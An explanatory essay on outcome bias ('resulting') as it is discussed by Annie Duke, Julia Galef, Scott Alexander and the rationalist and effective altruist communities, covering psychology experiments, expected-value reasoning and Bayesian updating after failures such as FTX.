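# Resulting, Process-Focused Norms and Julia Galef's Scout Mindset in Rationalist and Effective Altruist Circles

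## What resulting means and how the word reached rationalists and effective altruists

Resulting means judging the quality of a decision by the quality of its outcome. The word comes from poker, where a player can play a hand perfectly and still lose. Annie Duke, a former professional player, popularized it in a 2018 book on decision-making. Psychologists use a narrower term, outcome bias, for letting an outcome affect how people rate a decision when the outcome adds no relevant information about that decision.

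Rationalists and effective altruists, whose communities overlap, both rely on the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome. Rationalists try to reason and decide better, and their community centres on the forum LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and a training organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some effective altruists deliberately back long shots, such as research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked, so they often have to judge decisions that had poor results.

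### Pete Carroll's pass

*Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018) opens with the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots with 26 seconds left. They had the ball one yard from the goal line and up to three attempts to score. Nearly everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to call for a handoff to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best running backs in the league. Carroll called for a pass, New England intercepted it, and Seattle lost. Headlines the next day called his decision the worst play call in Super Bowl history.

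Duke thinks Carroll made a good decision and got unlucky. An incomplete pass would have stopped the clock and left Seattle two more plays in which to hand the ball to Lynch. The pass therefore offered an extra attempt at little risk, provided that interceptions were rare. Teams had thrown 66 passes from the one-yard line that season without an interception, and the interception rate over the previous fifteen seasons was about 2%. These figures show that an interception was unlikely, but deciding whether passing was better than running would also require the chance of scoring on each kind of play and the risk of a fumble. Duke's complaint about the critics holds even if the call was mediocre, because she thinks most of them were reacting to the interception. She expects that the headlines would have praised a brilliant surprise if the receiver had caught the ball.

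A post on the economics site Econlib (2015) had made the same objection in the month of the game. It said there was close to zero chance that more than a handful of commentators would have attacked the pass had it won the game. Two days before Duke's book came out, the Philadelphia Eagles scored in another Super Bowl with a trick play in which a tight end threw the ball. In *The Philly Special*, a newsletter named after that play, Duke compared it with Carroll's call. She argued that both calls were unexpected and well reasoned, but the one that worked was praised and the other was condemned.

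### Four combinations of decision and outcome

Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by what the decision maker could have known before the outcome, while judging it ex post means judging it with the outcome known. The process norm is the rule that people should judge a decision by the reasoning behind it and the information available at the time.

For a gamble with known odds, the usual ex ante measure is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Duke gave the example of a fair coin at two-to-one odds in Nautilus' interview *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), a few months before the book came out. Someone who stakes $1 to win $2 has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents a flip. Duke would take that bet, and would not call it a mistake after losing ten flips in a row, which happens about once in a thousand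 runs of ten. Whoever offers the bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents a flip but still wins half the time. A single flip can therefore produce any of the four combinations of good or bad decision and good or bad outcome.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Taking the two-to-one odds and winning | Taking the odds and losing; Carroll's pass, in Duke's view |
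| **Bad decision** | Offering the odds and winning; driving home drunk and arriving safely | Offering the odds and losing; driving home drunk and crashing |

Someone who is resulting sees only the top left and bottom right of this table. Duke asks executives she advises to bring their best and worst decisions of the past year, and says they always bring their best and worst results. One chief executive named firing his company's president as his worst decision. He had compared the company with its competitors, worked with the president on his weaknesses, hired a coach for him, and considered splitting the job. The search for a successor then went badly and sales fell. When Duke put the story to the group, everyone agreed the decision had been reasonable given what the company knew. The executive still thought he should have seen the failure coming. Duke calls this hindsight bias, the tendency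 to see an outcome as inevitable once one knows it.

Duke compares real decisions to flipping a coin that nobody has examined. They are harder to grade than ordinary coin flips because the decision maker has to estimate the probabilities, and a careless estimate can make a poor bet look good. In *Thinking in Bets* she therefore writes that a good process "must include an attempt to accurately represent our own state of knowledge".

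Duke did not coin the word. She writes that more experienced players warned her about resulting when she started playing poker, in 1992. If she remembers their wording exactly, players were using the term by then. Before her book, the more familiar phrase in poker was "results-oriented thinking", which is confusing outside poker because "results-oriented" is a compliment in job advertisements.

### Testing the effect of outcomes

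Carroll's critics may have had football reasons for disliking the pass, and his call and the Eagles' trick play were different decisions. Isolating the effect of an outcome requires holding the decision fixed and changing only the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*.

In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. The students rated the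 successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. The other ratings were equal, in part because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no, although those seven had also shown the bias.

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the case described. The third experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also shifted with the result of the option he had turned down.

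In the fifth experiment, a worse decision could lead to a better outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other, the "mystery deck", was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which is some evidence that the mystery deck is mostly black, and makes less sense after a red one. Yet the students put more trust in the classmate who had made the worse choice. When the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

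In their experiments, Baron and Hershey gave the judge everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome could add nothing, but they did not conclude that outcomes are irrelevant in general. Outside the laboratory, a judge usually knows less, and the outcome is then evidence about what the decision maker knew. Someone who has heard only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect a bad decision. This evidence matters more when decision makers have a motive to misrepresent what they knew. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, as they can by drawing cards from an unknown deck. So a person who appeals to the process norm has to show the reasoning and information behind the decision, since without them the outcome may be the best evidence anyone has.

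The original samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, having preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant saw only one version. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large for psychology, but they come from a single scenario, and neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome.

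Participants in the replication were also asked whether they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said they should not, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Those 44 still showed the bias, by 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. For the rest, part of the effect may come from disagreeing with the process norm rather than failing to live up to it. But they answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given.

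### Wins to skill, losses to luck

Duke describes a second error, which people make about their own results. In an interview for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, she said that people put their bad outcomes down to bad luck and their good ones down to great decision-making. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. People do the reverse when they judge others, giving them too much blame and too little credit.

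After a loss, resulting and the self-serving habit lead to opposite mistakes. The chief executive who fired his president was resulting, and blamed a reasonable decision for a bad year. A poker player with the self-serving habit blames the cards for a bad play. "It was a good decision that got unlucky" would correct the chief executive's mistake but excuse the poker player's. After a win, both errors let a lucky mistake pass for skill. Duke raised that problem at a 2019 sports business conference, where she said that most people justify their bad decisions by their good outcomes, according to Wharton's *How to Learn From Wins and Losses and Other Lessons From Poker*.

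Duke still thinks results carry information. In the Nautilus interview she says that she could learn little about a driver from one car accident but a lot from fifteen in a year. A single result is also more informative in some games than in others. A chess player who loses has almost certainly made a bad move and can look for it, whereas a poker player who loses a hand may have made none. Duke objects to treating a small sample as a reliable signal, and how much a single result should change anyone's mind is a question for probability theory. She advises keeping the result out of the discussion. She says that when strong players ask for an opinion on a hand, they describe it only up to the point of decision.

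### From poker to LessWrong and the EA Forum

Rationalists knew the idea long before they had the word. It was already old when Baron and Hershey wrote about it in 1988. They quote the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 on people who blame an agent for what came about by chance, and the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision "is therefore a bet" and called this a very familiar elementary point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, was writing about hindsight bias by 2007, and those posts became part of the forum's core reading. He also held that "rationalists should win", meaning that a method that keeps losing is bad, however respectable it looks. That slogan puts more weight on outcomes than a strict reading of the process norm would.

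Duke's book could seem familiar to a reader with this background. *Annie Duke's Thinking in Bets* (2020), a blog review subtitled "Old bias in a new bottle", finds no new ideas in the book for people who know the LessWrong community. The reviewer wanted more on the Bayesian reasoning behind the advice and more help with separating luck from skill. Duke's main suggestion for separating them is to ask whether one would expect the result to repeat. The review is one reader's opinion, but it is consistent with the dates.

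The clearest link between Duke and the two communities is Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 and was its president until 2016. She later wrote *The Scout Mindset*, about the motivation to see things as they are. Galef was also known among effective altruists, and in 2017 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, published a long interview with her, *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*. In May 2018, three months after *Thinking in Bets* appeared, Duke was the guest on episode 208 of Galef's podcast Rationally Speaking, *Annie Duke on "Thinking in bets"*. They debated why people overlook the role of luck in their decisions and whether expressing uncertainty makes a person look weak.

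They also discussed defensive decision-making, in which people choose the option that will bring them the least blame if it fails, even when another option is better. Resulting encourages this. For example, few people would have blamed Carroll if he had called for the expected handoff and the defence had stopped Lynch. A coach who knows that critics judge by results therefore has a reason to prefer the conventional play, even when an unconventional one has a higher expected value. The same pressure would push a charitable funder towards safe grants.

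On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a user named Smer asked how the community balances outcome against process. Smer quoted the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who argued in 2010 that people who reward leaders for outcomes overestimate how much those leaders control. One commenter replied that EA tends to focus on outcomes, which is understandable when so many other charities give outcomes little attention, but that the focus can go too far. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because someone who wants the best outcomes over many decisions should choose by expected value, which is assessed before the outcome is known. They do conflict when a funder has to decide whether to trust someone again based on only a few results.

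No one has established when "resulting" was first used on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The word appears in neither Smer's question nor the published description of the *Rationally Speaking* episode. The firm dates come from Duke's own publicity: the Nautilus interview in November 2017, the book in February 2018 and Galef's podcast that May. In June 2026, the Amstat News column *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026) was still introducing resulting to American statisticians as a term from poker.

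## Galef's case for judging yourself accurately

Applying the process norm after a failure usually means relying on the decision maker, who knows most about the reasoning behind the decision but would also like to be excused. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Galef argues against giving in to that wish. She contrasts scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are, with soldier mindset, which is reasoning that defends existing beliefs. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning because what a person wants to be true influences it.

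Galef's first example is the case of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the French army wrongly convicted of spying in the 1890s. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022) retells it. The investigators believed a handwriting expert who matched Dreyfus's handwriting to an incriminating document, but dismissed a second expert who disagreed, because he had connections to Jewish bankers. When the leaks resumed after Dreyfus was imprisoned, they decided that another spy must have similar handwriting. Galef stresses that the investigators thought they were being objective. Someone who blames a failure on bad luck may be just as sincere.

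Galef came to the subject through teaching. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, she says she once assumed that people would reason better if they learned about biases and fallacies. But many people who know about biases only find them in others. She decided that people mainly lacked the motivation to apply that knowledge to themselves.

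The book was popular among effective altruists. Rob Bensinger, in *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (2021), called it the best book for recruiting people to the movement, although little of it is about EA. The EA Forum's *Scout mindset* topic page lists a 2023 post on developing a psychological scale to measure the trait.

### What self-deception offers

Galef thinks people deceive themselves to protect things they need. Bensinger's outline lists six. Comfort, self-esteem, and morale (the drive to do hard things) are emotional, while persuading people, looking good, and belonging to a group are social. A failed project can threaten most of them at once. A manager who concludes that her project failed through bad luck keeps her self-esteem, looks better to her board, and stays on good terms with the colleagues who backed it.

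Galef doubts that people practice what the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality, giving up accuracy only where false beliefs serve their goals. Her main reason is present bias, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards. People feel better as soon as they decide that a failure was not their fault, but they benefit from admitting a mistake only later, when they avoid repeating it.

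She adds that people overlook the habits they are practising. Admitting an error about politics may bring no direct benefit, but it strengthens a habit that helps with a business or a relationship. False beliefs also tend to require more false beliefs. In one of her examples, a man overrates his own attractiveness and then has to explain why so few women want to date him. He decides that women are shallow, and when other people disagree, he decides that they are lying. These arguments suggest that people deceive themselves too often, but they don't show by how much. Galef told Greenberg that she could not promise that scout mindset is better in every situation.

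Her other main claim is that people can get the same benefits honestly. For comfort and self-esteem, she recommends looking for thoughts that are both consoling and true. She once spent a week telling herself that she did not need to apologise to a friend. Then she drafted an apology in her head, found that she could bear to deliver it, and saw that she owed one. Planning for the unwelcome possibility had weakened her urge to deny it. The same method would work for a failed decision. Someone who has already worked out how to tell the funders will find it easier to ask whether the failure was avoidable.

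Galef separates epistemic confidence (how sure a person is of a claim) from social confidence (how self-assured a person seems). She argues that when someone is trying to persuade them, listeners respond mostly to social confidence. When Jeff Bezos was raising money for Amazon, he told investors that it had about a 70% chance of failing. Galef gathered recollections from people who invested anyway, and they remembered his passion, energy and preparation. That group excludes anyone who decided not to invest because of the warning.

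On belonging, Galef advises people to hold their group identities lightly and choose communities that respect changing one's mind. She also suggests taking pride in being a scout, so that admitting an error feels immediately rewarding.

### Bets that will probably fail

Morale is harder to replace. Many people believe founders have to be certain of success. Galef calls this the self-belief model, in which conviction makes people attempt hard things and persist until their optimism comes true. In *Self-belief vs. the odds*, Lui defends part of this model, arguing that people who expect to fail feel setbacks more keenly and have less energy than competitors who are not worried about failing.

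In her chapter on motivation, Galef answers that people who are certain miss information they need. Knowing the odds helps people choose between goals, change a plan as conditions change, and decide how much to stake. Shellye Archambeau, for example, wanted to run a major technology company. After the dot-com crash, experienced executives were competing for those jobs, so she stopped insisting on a major company and became chief executive of Zaplet, which was almost bankrupt. According to *Book Review*, a pseudonymous post about the book on the forum The Motte, she built Zaplet into a business worth over $400 million.

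Galef's scouts are motivated by the thought that a bet is worth taking. By her account, Bezos estimated that about 10% of internet start-ups succeeded, and raised that to about 30% for Amazon because of his abilities and his idea. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each. When interviewers asked Musk why he would start a company that would probably fail, he answered that some things are important enough to try anyway.

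Galef illustrates the reasoning with a die roll in which a player wins $1,000 on a six and pays $1 on any other number. The player will probably lose, but the expected value is 1/6 × $1,000 − 5/6 × $1, or about $166. A company's value is harder to estimate, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that failure would cost a founder $1 million in savings and lost salary, and that success would be worth $50 million. At Musk's 10%, the expected value is 0.1 × $50 million − 0.9 × $1 million, or $4.1 million. If the true chance were 1%, the expected value would be about minus $0.5 million, but a founder who was certain of success could not tell the two cases apart.

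This also explains how someone who knew the odds can take a loss calmly. If ten founders each take a bet with a 10% chance of success, about nine will fail after making the same good decision. Each should have expected to fail, so failing gives them little reason to think they chose badly. Bezos and Musk also asked beforehand whether they could live with failing. Bezos imagined being 80 and thought he would be proud of having tried. Musk expected to avoid personal ruin and thought even a failed Tesla might change how people saw electric cars.

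Galef also tells readers to think about all the bets they will make in their lives. If they keep taking bets with positive expected value, she writes, the "variance will mostly wash out in the long run". Ten independent bets with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. But this helps only people who have enough left after a loss to bet again. Someone who stakes everything on the first bet has a 90% chance of being unable to make a second, which is why Galef wants people to use the odds to decide how much to stake.

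Galef chose founders who had succeeded spectacularly. A single founder who succeeded without being certain of it is enough to refute the claim that founders must be certain of success. But showing that realistic founders do better than overconfident ones would require data on the failures in both groups.

It is also unclear whether the odds were accurate. If Musk's two companies were independent bets at 10%, both would succeed only one time in a hundred. Greenberg raised this with Galef, and Smus has the same doubt in *The Scout Mindset by Julia Galef*. Galef agreed that Musk may have been underconfident, although she did not yet count Tesla as a success, and his figure for SpaceX was the chance of reaching orbit. Bezos, Galef's model scout, may have been overconfident. Economic Motivation's *Probabilistic Thinking* (2024) quotes him as saying, in retrospect, that he had given himself "better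 than the real odds". If he meant his 30% estimate, it was somewhat too high.

### Asking what policy produced the failure

Galef gave her most direct advice about bad outcomes in *Tribe of Mentors* (2017), Tim Ferriss's collection of advice from well-known people, while she was writing *The Scout Mindset*. Meaning Ring's *Life Advice from Julia Galef* (2019) reprints her answers, and *Julia Galef Inspirational Quotes* (2018) gives the page as 164. When something goes badly, she asks herself, "What policy was I following that produced this bad outcome". She then keeps following that policy if she still expects it to give the best results overall, including the occasional failure.

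Her example is a traveller who always aims to reach the airport 1 hour and 20 minutes before a flight. One day an accident blocks the highway and the traveller just misses the plane. Aiming for two hours would have prevented this, but it would have added 40 minutes of waiting to every other trip. Suppose missing a flight means losing ten hours. Leaving earlier is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than one missed flight per 15 trips. A traveller who has missed one flight in a hundred should keep the old policy, but one who has missed three in twenty should probably leave earlier.

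Galef applies the same question to false alarms. She was on a train in New Jersey one winter when she saw what looked like a fire on the tracks, and she went to find the conductor. The railway was using flames to melt ice. She felt silly at first, then decided she should keep checking for possible dangers that would be very bad if real, even though most would turn out to be nothing.

The word "still" matters in her question because the traveller may have learned something from the failure. If the highway now has accidents every week, 80 minutes is no longer enough. The habit also requires the traveller to describe the policy honestly. A traveller who aims for 80 minutes but usually leaves late has been following a different policy, which is the one to examine.

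In the same set of answers, Galef warns that most advice is bad because it treats everyone alike, when some people are too hard on themselves and others are already too self-forgiving. Her policy question could harm a self-forgiving person by giving them a respectable reason to carry on as before.

### Testing an excuse

*The Scout Mindset* contains several thought experiments for noticing bias in one's own judgment. In each, people change a detail that should not matter and check whether their judgment changes. In the double standard test, they ask whether they would judge the same behaviour differently in someone else. In the outsider test, they imagine what someone new to their position would do. A manager whose project has lost money could use this test to decide whether to continue, since a newcomer would have no past decision to defend.

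The selective skeptic test is the most useful for excuses. People imagine that the same evidence supported the opposite conclusion and ask how credible they would then find it. Galef used the test on her own research. She had found plenty of flaws in the methods of a study that claimed soldier mindset makes people more successful. Then she imagined that the study had found the reverse, and realised she would gladly have cited it in her book. She rechecked the studies she had planned to cite in her favour and dropped most of them.

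Someone explaining a failure can do the same. An investor who blames a loss on an unforeseeable market shock might imagine that the shock had made her money instead. If she would have taken credit for that gain, she is invoking luck selectively.

Scott Alexander qualified Galef's argument in his 2021 review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, noting that by Bayes' rule, people should accept evidence for plausible claims more readily than evidence for implausible ones. He would believe a friend who reported seeing a coyote in the California hills but doubt one who reported a polar bear. Treating two excuses differently is therefore not always biased. An investor with twenty good years has better grounds for blaming a loss on luck than a beginner does, provided she kept an honest record.

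Galef also suggests imagining a bet. Someone who feels sure they were right in a quarrel can imagine describing it to a neutral judge, without revealing who took which side, and staking $1,000 on the verdict. Many people find they are less sure than they thought. For a failed decision, the description would have to leave out the outcome, as Duke's poker players leave out the end of a hand.

Galef therefore accepts the process norm but makes it hard to use as an excuse. She says that being wrong does not necessarily mean a person did anything wrong, and that people should see it as a chance to update. But she contrasts people who excuse a bad forecast by saying they were almost right with superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records and review their process to learn from the error. She also asks readers to decide in advance what will count as success or failure, so that they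 cannot change the standard later. Her hardest question is whether they can name times when they were in soldier mindset. She thinks that people who cannot are probably failing to notice it.

By these standards, announcing low odds does little to show that someone judges themselves accurately. Alexander added the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried to Galef's list of realistic founders because Bankman-Fried had reportedly put his own chances of success at 20% to 25%. His exchange collapsed the next year, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

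Galef does not seem to have borrowed Duke's term "resulting". It appears in neither Bensinger's chapter-by-chapter outline nor the Clearer Thinking interview. She may use it in passing in the book, but it is not one of her main terms. She writes about expected value, variance and bets worth taking.

### Whether self-deception can pay

Critics have mostly doubted that Galef's substitutes work as well as the illusions they replace. Alexander's largely admiring review found the advice on coping "a little facile" at times, since much of it tells people to hold true beliefs and feel good anyway. Matuschak, in *The Scout Mindset*, accepts that seeing the truth can be liberating but does not think it can replace morale. Galef partly concedes this. She told Greenberg that expected value does not keep people motivated through an ordinary working day, when they think about the next deadline or the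 last milestone, but she thinks it matters when they decide whether to take a risk and when they look back on their choices.

Some psychologists think some self-deception is necessary. Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson wrote a book against self-justification, yet they concluded that without any of it people would torture themselves with regret. Galef replied that they had left out a third option, which is to admit that you could have done better, learn from it, and feel all right. She said she knows people who can do this.

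Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that mentally healthy people tend to overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects, and that these illusions help them be happy and productive. Galef thinks the research linking self-deception to happiness is badly flawed. One of her complaints is that people confuse self-deception with dwelling on the good side of a situation, which need not involve any false belief. She grants that self-deception can make people happy, but objects that it does so by eroding their judgment.

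Overconfidence may also bring social and competitive rewards. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) found that people who overrated their own ability gained status in groups because others thought them more competent. They spoke more and seemed more at ease, so Galef could attribute their status to social confidence, but not everyone can act that way without the false belief. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) used a mathematical model to show that overconfidence can be an advantage when rivals compete for a prize worth much more than they would lose by fighting over it, because overconfident people claim prizes that a realist would leave to someone else. The model does not establish how often real life meets that condition.

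Smus objects to what he calls Galef's absolutist framing, and says he can imagine being worse off if he knew exactly how long he would live. In the interview, Galef made the more modest claim that people are in scout mindset less often than they should be, which can be true even if there are many cases where knowing the truth makes someone worse off.

Advocacy may be an exception. In *Objectivity or Advocacy?*, an article on the ethics of psychological assessment, Benjamin Lovett (2022) found Galef's two mindsets a useful framework but thought that scout mindset only sometimes makes advocates more effective. Galef's best evidence that it helps is the Humane League, an animal rights group that used to picket laboratories to stop animal testing. When the group evaluated its campaign, it found that the pickets rarely worked and saved few animals even when they did. It then began pressing agricultural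 companies to treat their animals better, and helped far more animals. Accuracy clearly helped the group choose a campaign, but this example does not show whether it also helps someone argue for a cause in front of an audience.

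## How much one bad result should change your mind

Galef's policy question is whether a policy still looks best after it has failed, and the answer depends on how much new information the failure provided. In January 2024, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten against learning much from dramatic events. He thinks people should estimate in advance how often each kind of disaster will happen, and change the estimate only slightly when one happens.

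His first example is whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. He imagines someone who gives even odds to two theories, one in which the chance that a lab leak causes a pandemic is 33% per decade and one in which it is 10%. The forecast for the next decade is the average, about 21%. If Covid did leak, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 77%, because a leak was 3.3 times as likely under that theory as under the second. The new forecast is 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or a little under 28% (Alexander's rounding gives 27.5%). If Covid did not leak, the forecast falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of Covid should hardly affect the decision.

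The forecast moves so little because a leak was already a serious possibility under both theories. Someone who had put 90% on a theory with a 1% risk and 10% on the theory with a 33% risk would raise their forecast from 4% to 26% after a leak. They should also demand stronger evidence that a leak had occurred, as with the polar bear in Alexander's review of Galef, though Alexander admits this rule is dangerous and easy to misuse.

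He argues that the same reasoning applies to terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, the American government could have studied how often attacks of each size occurred and concluded that an enormous one would come every fifty years or so. If it expected to regret, on that day, not having spent more on prevention, it could have spent the money beforehand. After the attacks, it would have checked the estimate and left the budget alone. Several readers objected that attacks are not independent. A successful one may attract imitators, and new security measures may explain why later attacks were no more frequent.

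### Opposite lessons from two scandals

Alexander, an effective altruist, admits to being defensive about his last example. After the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, people told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof, and to insist on strong boards. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Now people advised them to accuse nobody without proof and to keep boards from causing disruption. The advice on publicity also reversed, from staying quiet until a lawyer approves to telling your side immediately. Anyone who had fully learned the first set of lessons would have been badly prepared for the second case. Alexander thinks that good judgment comes from looking at many such cases, and that people who react fully to each one will swing between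 opposite mistakes.

But people can learn more from the details of a disaster than from the fact that it happened. One reader pointed out that a dramatic event produces far more evidence than an ordinary one, and from many sources, so people can check the accounts against each other. That makes it a good time to find out whether an old belief had any support.

Alexander lists exceptions of his own. An event can expose a flaw in the model behind a forecast, as it would if investigators traced an attack to a group that had only just taken up terrorism. An event can also be something people had thought nearly impossible, so if King Charles turned out to be an alien lizard, they should wonder whether Joe Biden is one too. Some discoveries have little to do with how often something happens. A spouse who cheats at the first opportunity, for example, will probably cheat again. An event may also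 remind people to update an old estimate with years of data they had neglected. Finally, a city hit by a hurricane needs aid whatever anyone concludes about future storms.

He considers coordination the most fundamental exception. Hollywood insiders already knew about sexual abuse in their industry, so the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein taught them little. But once the allegations were public, each opponent of abuse could expect the others to join a campaign, which made the campaign possible.

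Whether FTX was an exception depends on how likely one had thought such a fraud was. A reader asked Alexander how many billion-dollar frauds motivated by effective altruism he had expected per decade. The reader complained that Alexander had done the arithmetic for other events but skipped it for the one he felt defensive about.

### Forecasts that come true

Alexander is just as strict about successful predictions. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, the betting market Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 60% chance of winning. Metaculus, a forecasting site where users risk their reputations instead of money, gave him 50%. Trump won, but in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (2024), Alexander argued that the result was very weak evidence that Polymarket's estimate had been better.

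He had been 90% confident that Metaculus was more accurate than Polymarket, partly because a single French trader had pushed up Polymarket's price by betting tens of millions of dollars on Trump. After the result, Bayes' rule lowers that to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 88%. Readers could dispute the 90%, but someone who started undecided would still move only to about 55% in Polymarket's favour.

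The problem is the same as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two coins equally likely and sees five heads in a row should still give the fair coin a 29% chance. If the coin is biased, they would need roughly 150 flips before they could expect to be 95% sure of it. Two forecasters who differ by ten points on presidential elections might therefore not live long enough to learn from the results which of them was better.

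Warnings that have not come true work the same way. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also by Alexander, compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. In the first, each new type of weapon sent there carries a 2% risk that Russia uses a nuclear weapon, and in the second the risk is zero. If both theories start at 50%, sending three new types of weapon without a nuclear strike lowers the first only to 48.5%. In *Against Recent Events*, Bryan Caplan similarly promises not to claim that recent events vindicate him, including the result of a bet.

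### When one failure should count heavily

In the days after FTX collapsed, effective altruists argued about whether the collapse should make them take their critics' views more seriously. One EA Forum user wanted the movement to discount some hostile critics who said the collapse fitted what they had always believed. A commenter objected that, under Bayes' rule, if the collapse was more likely on the critics' view than on the alternative, it raises the probability of that view, even if the critics are acting in bad faith. The first user replied that this reasoning fails for some accusations, such as the claim that effective altruists are eugenicists. The commenter answered that if an accusation did not make the collapse any more likely, the collapse was not evidence for it. The commenter also warned that critics sometimes make a vague prediction more specific after the event.

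The commenter was right about the rule, and Alexander's calculations are consistent with it. The rule determines the direction of an update but not its size, which can be large. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a team is careful, and that careful teams fail 10% of the time and careless ones 60%. The odds that the team is careful start at 4 to 1. A failure is six times as likely from a careless team, so one failure changes the odds to 4 to 6, or 40%. A success is 2.25 times as likely from a careful team, so one success changes the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%.

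These two updates have to balance. The team had a 20% chance of failing, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% equals the original 80%. Someone who plans to keep their estimate of the team unchanged after a failure must therefore also keep it unchanged after a success.

With other assumptions the same single failure can matter far less, or more:

| Failure rate, careful / careless | Confidence before | After one failure | After one success |
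|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 60% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 10% / 12% | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% / 98% | 80% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% / 60% | 99% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% / 60% | 50% | 14% | 69% |

How much a bad result should change your mind depends mostly on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. When careless teams fail almost as rarely as careful ones, a failure is little evidence of which kind a team is. The same is true of long shots, which nearly everyone fails at. A charitable funder whose long shot fails has lost almost no credibility, although a success would have been good evidence of skill. But the failure doesn't count in the funder's favour either, and the funder's reputation still rests on whatever justified the 80% in the first place.

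A firm prior also protects a team from overreacting to one bad result, if the team has good grounds for that prior. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, recommends relying on prior knowledge when many people have already studied a problem, or when there will be few attempts and failure would be disastrous. For small, everyday actions that people repeat often, he prefers learning directly from results. He warns that people can cheat more easily when they judge themselves by their own model than by results, because they can change their beliefs until the model gives the answer they want.

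Repeated failures can outweigh even a good prior. In the original example, a second failure cuts confidence from 40% to 10%, and a third cuts it to under 2%. This assumes the failures are independent. If one market crash ruins three of a team's projects, the three failures count as little more than one.

The calculation does not include the amount of harm. Another EA Forum user thought people should update on FTX more as they would if Bankman-Fried had nearly committed an $8 billion fraud than as they would if eight effective altruists had each committed a $1 billion fraud. A second user replied that FTX's other founders had also supported the movement, and that parts of EA shared some of the company's problems, such as poor governance. The two users disagreed about how many data points FTX provided. The first user's comparison also implies that near misses deserve almost as much attention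 as disasters. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that the absence of a nuclear war does not excuse the leaders who brought about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Odds that nobody knows

The failure rates in these examples are invented. David MacIver, in *Life is neither poker nor tennis* (2020), thinks this is where Duke goes wrong, though he had defended her basic point two months earlier. He had stockpiled food in case Brexit caused shortages, and when people said that not needing it proved him wrong, he used her word "resulting" to answer them in *Good strategies often fail*. His objection is that poker has a fixed structure, an opponent, and a single measure of success, and players can calculate the odds. They learn to disregard bad luck because in poker that is almost always right, so they never learn to recognise when it isn't. Duke accepts that real odds are uncertain, so the objection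 applies more to the habits her readers may pick up than to her stated view.

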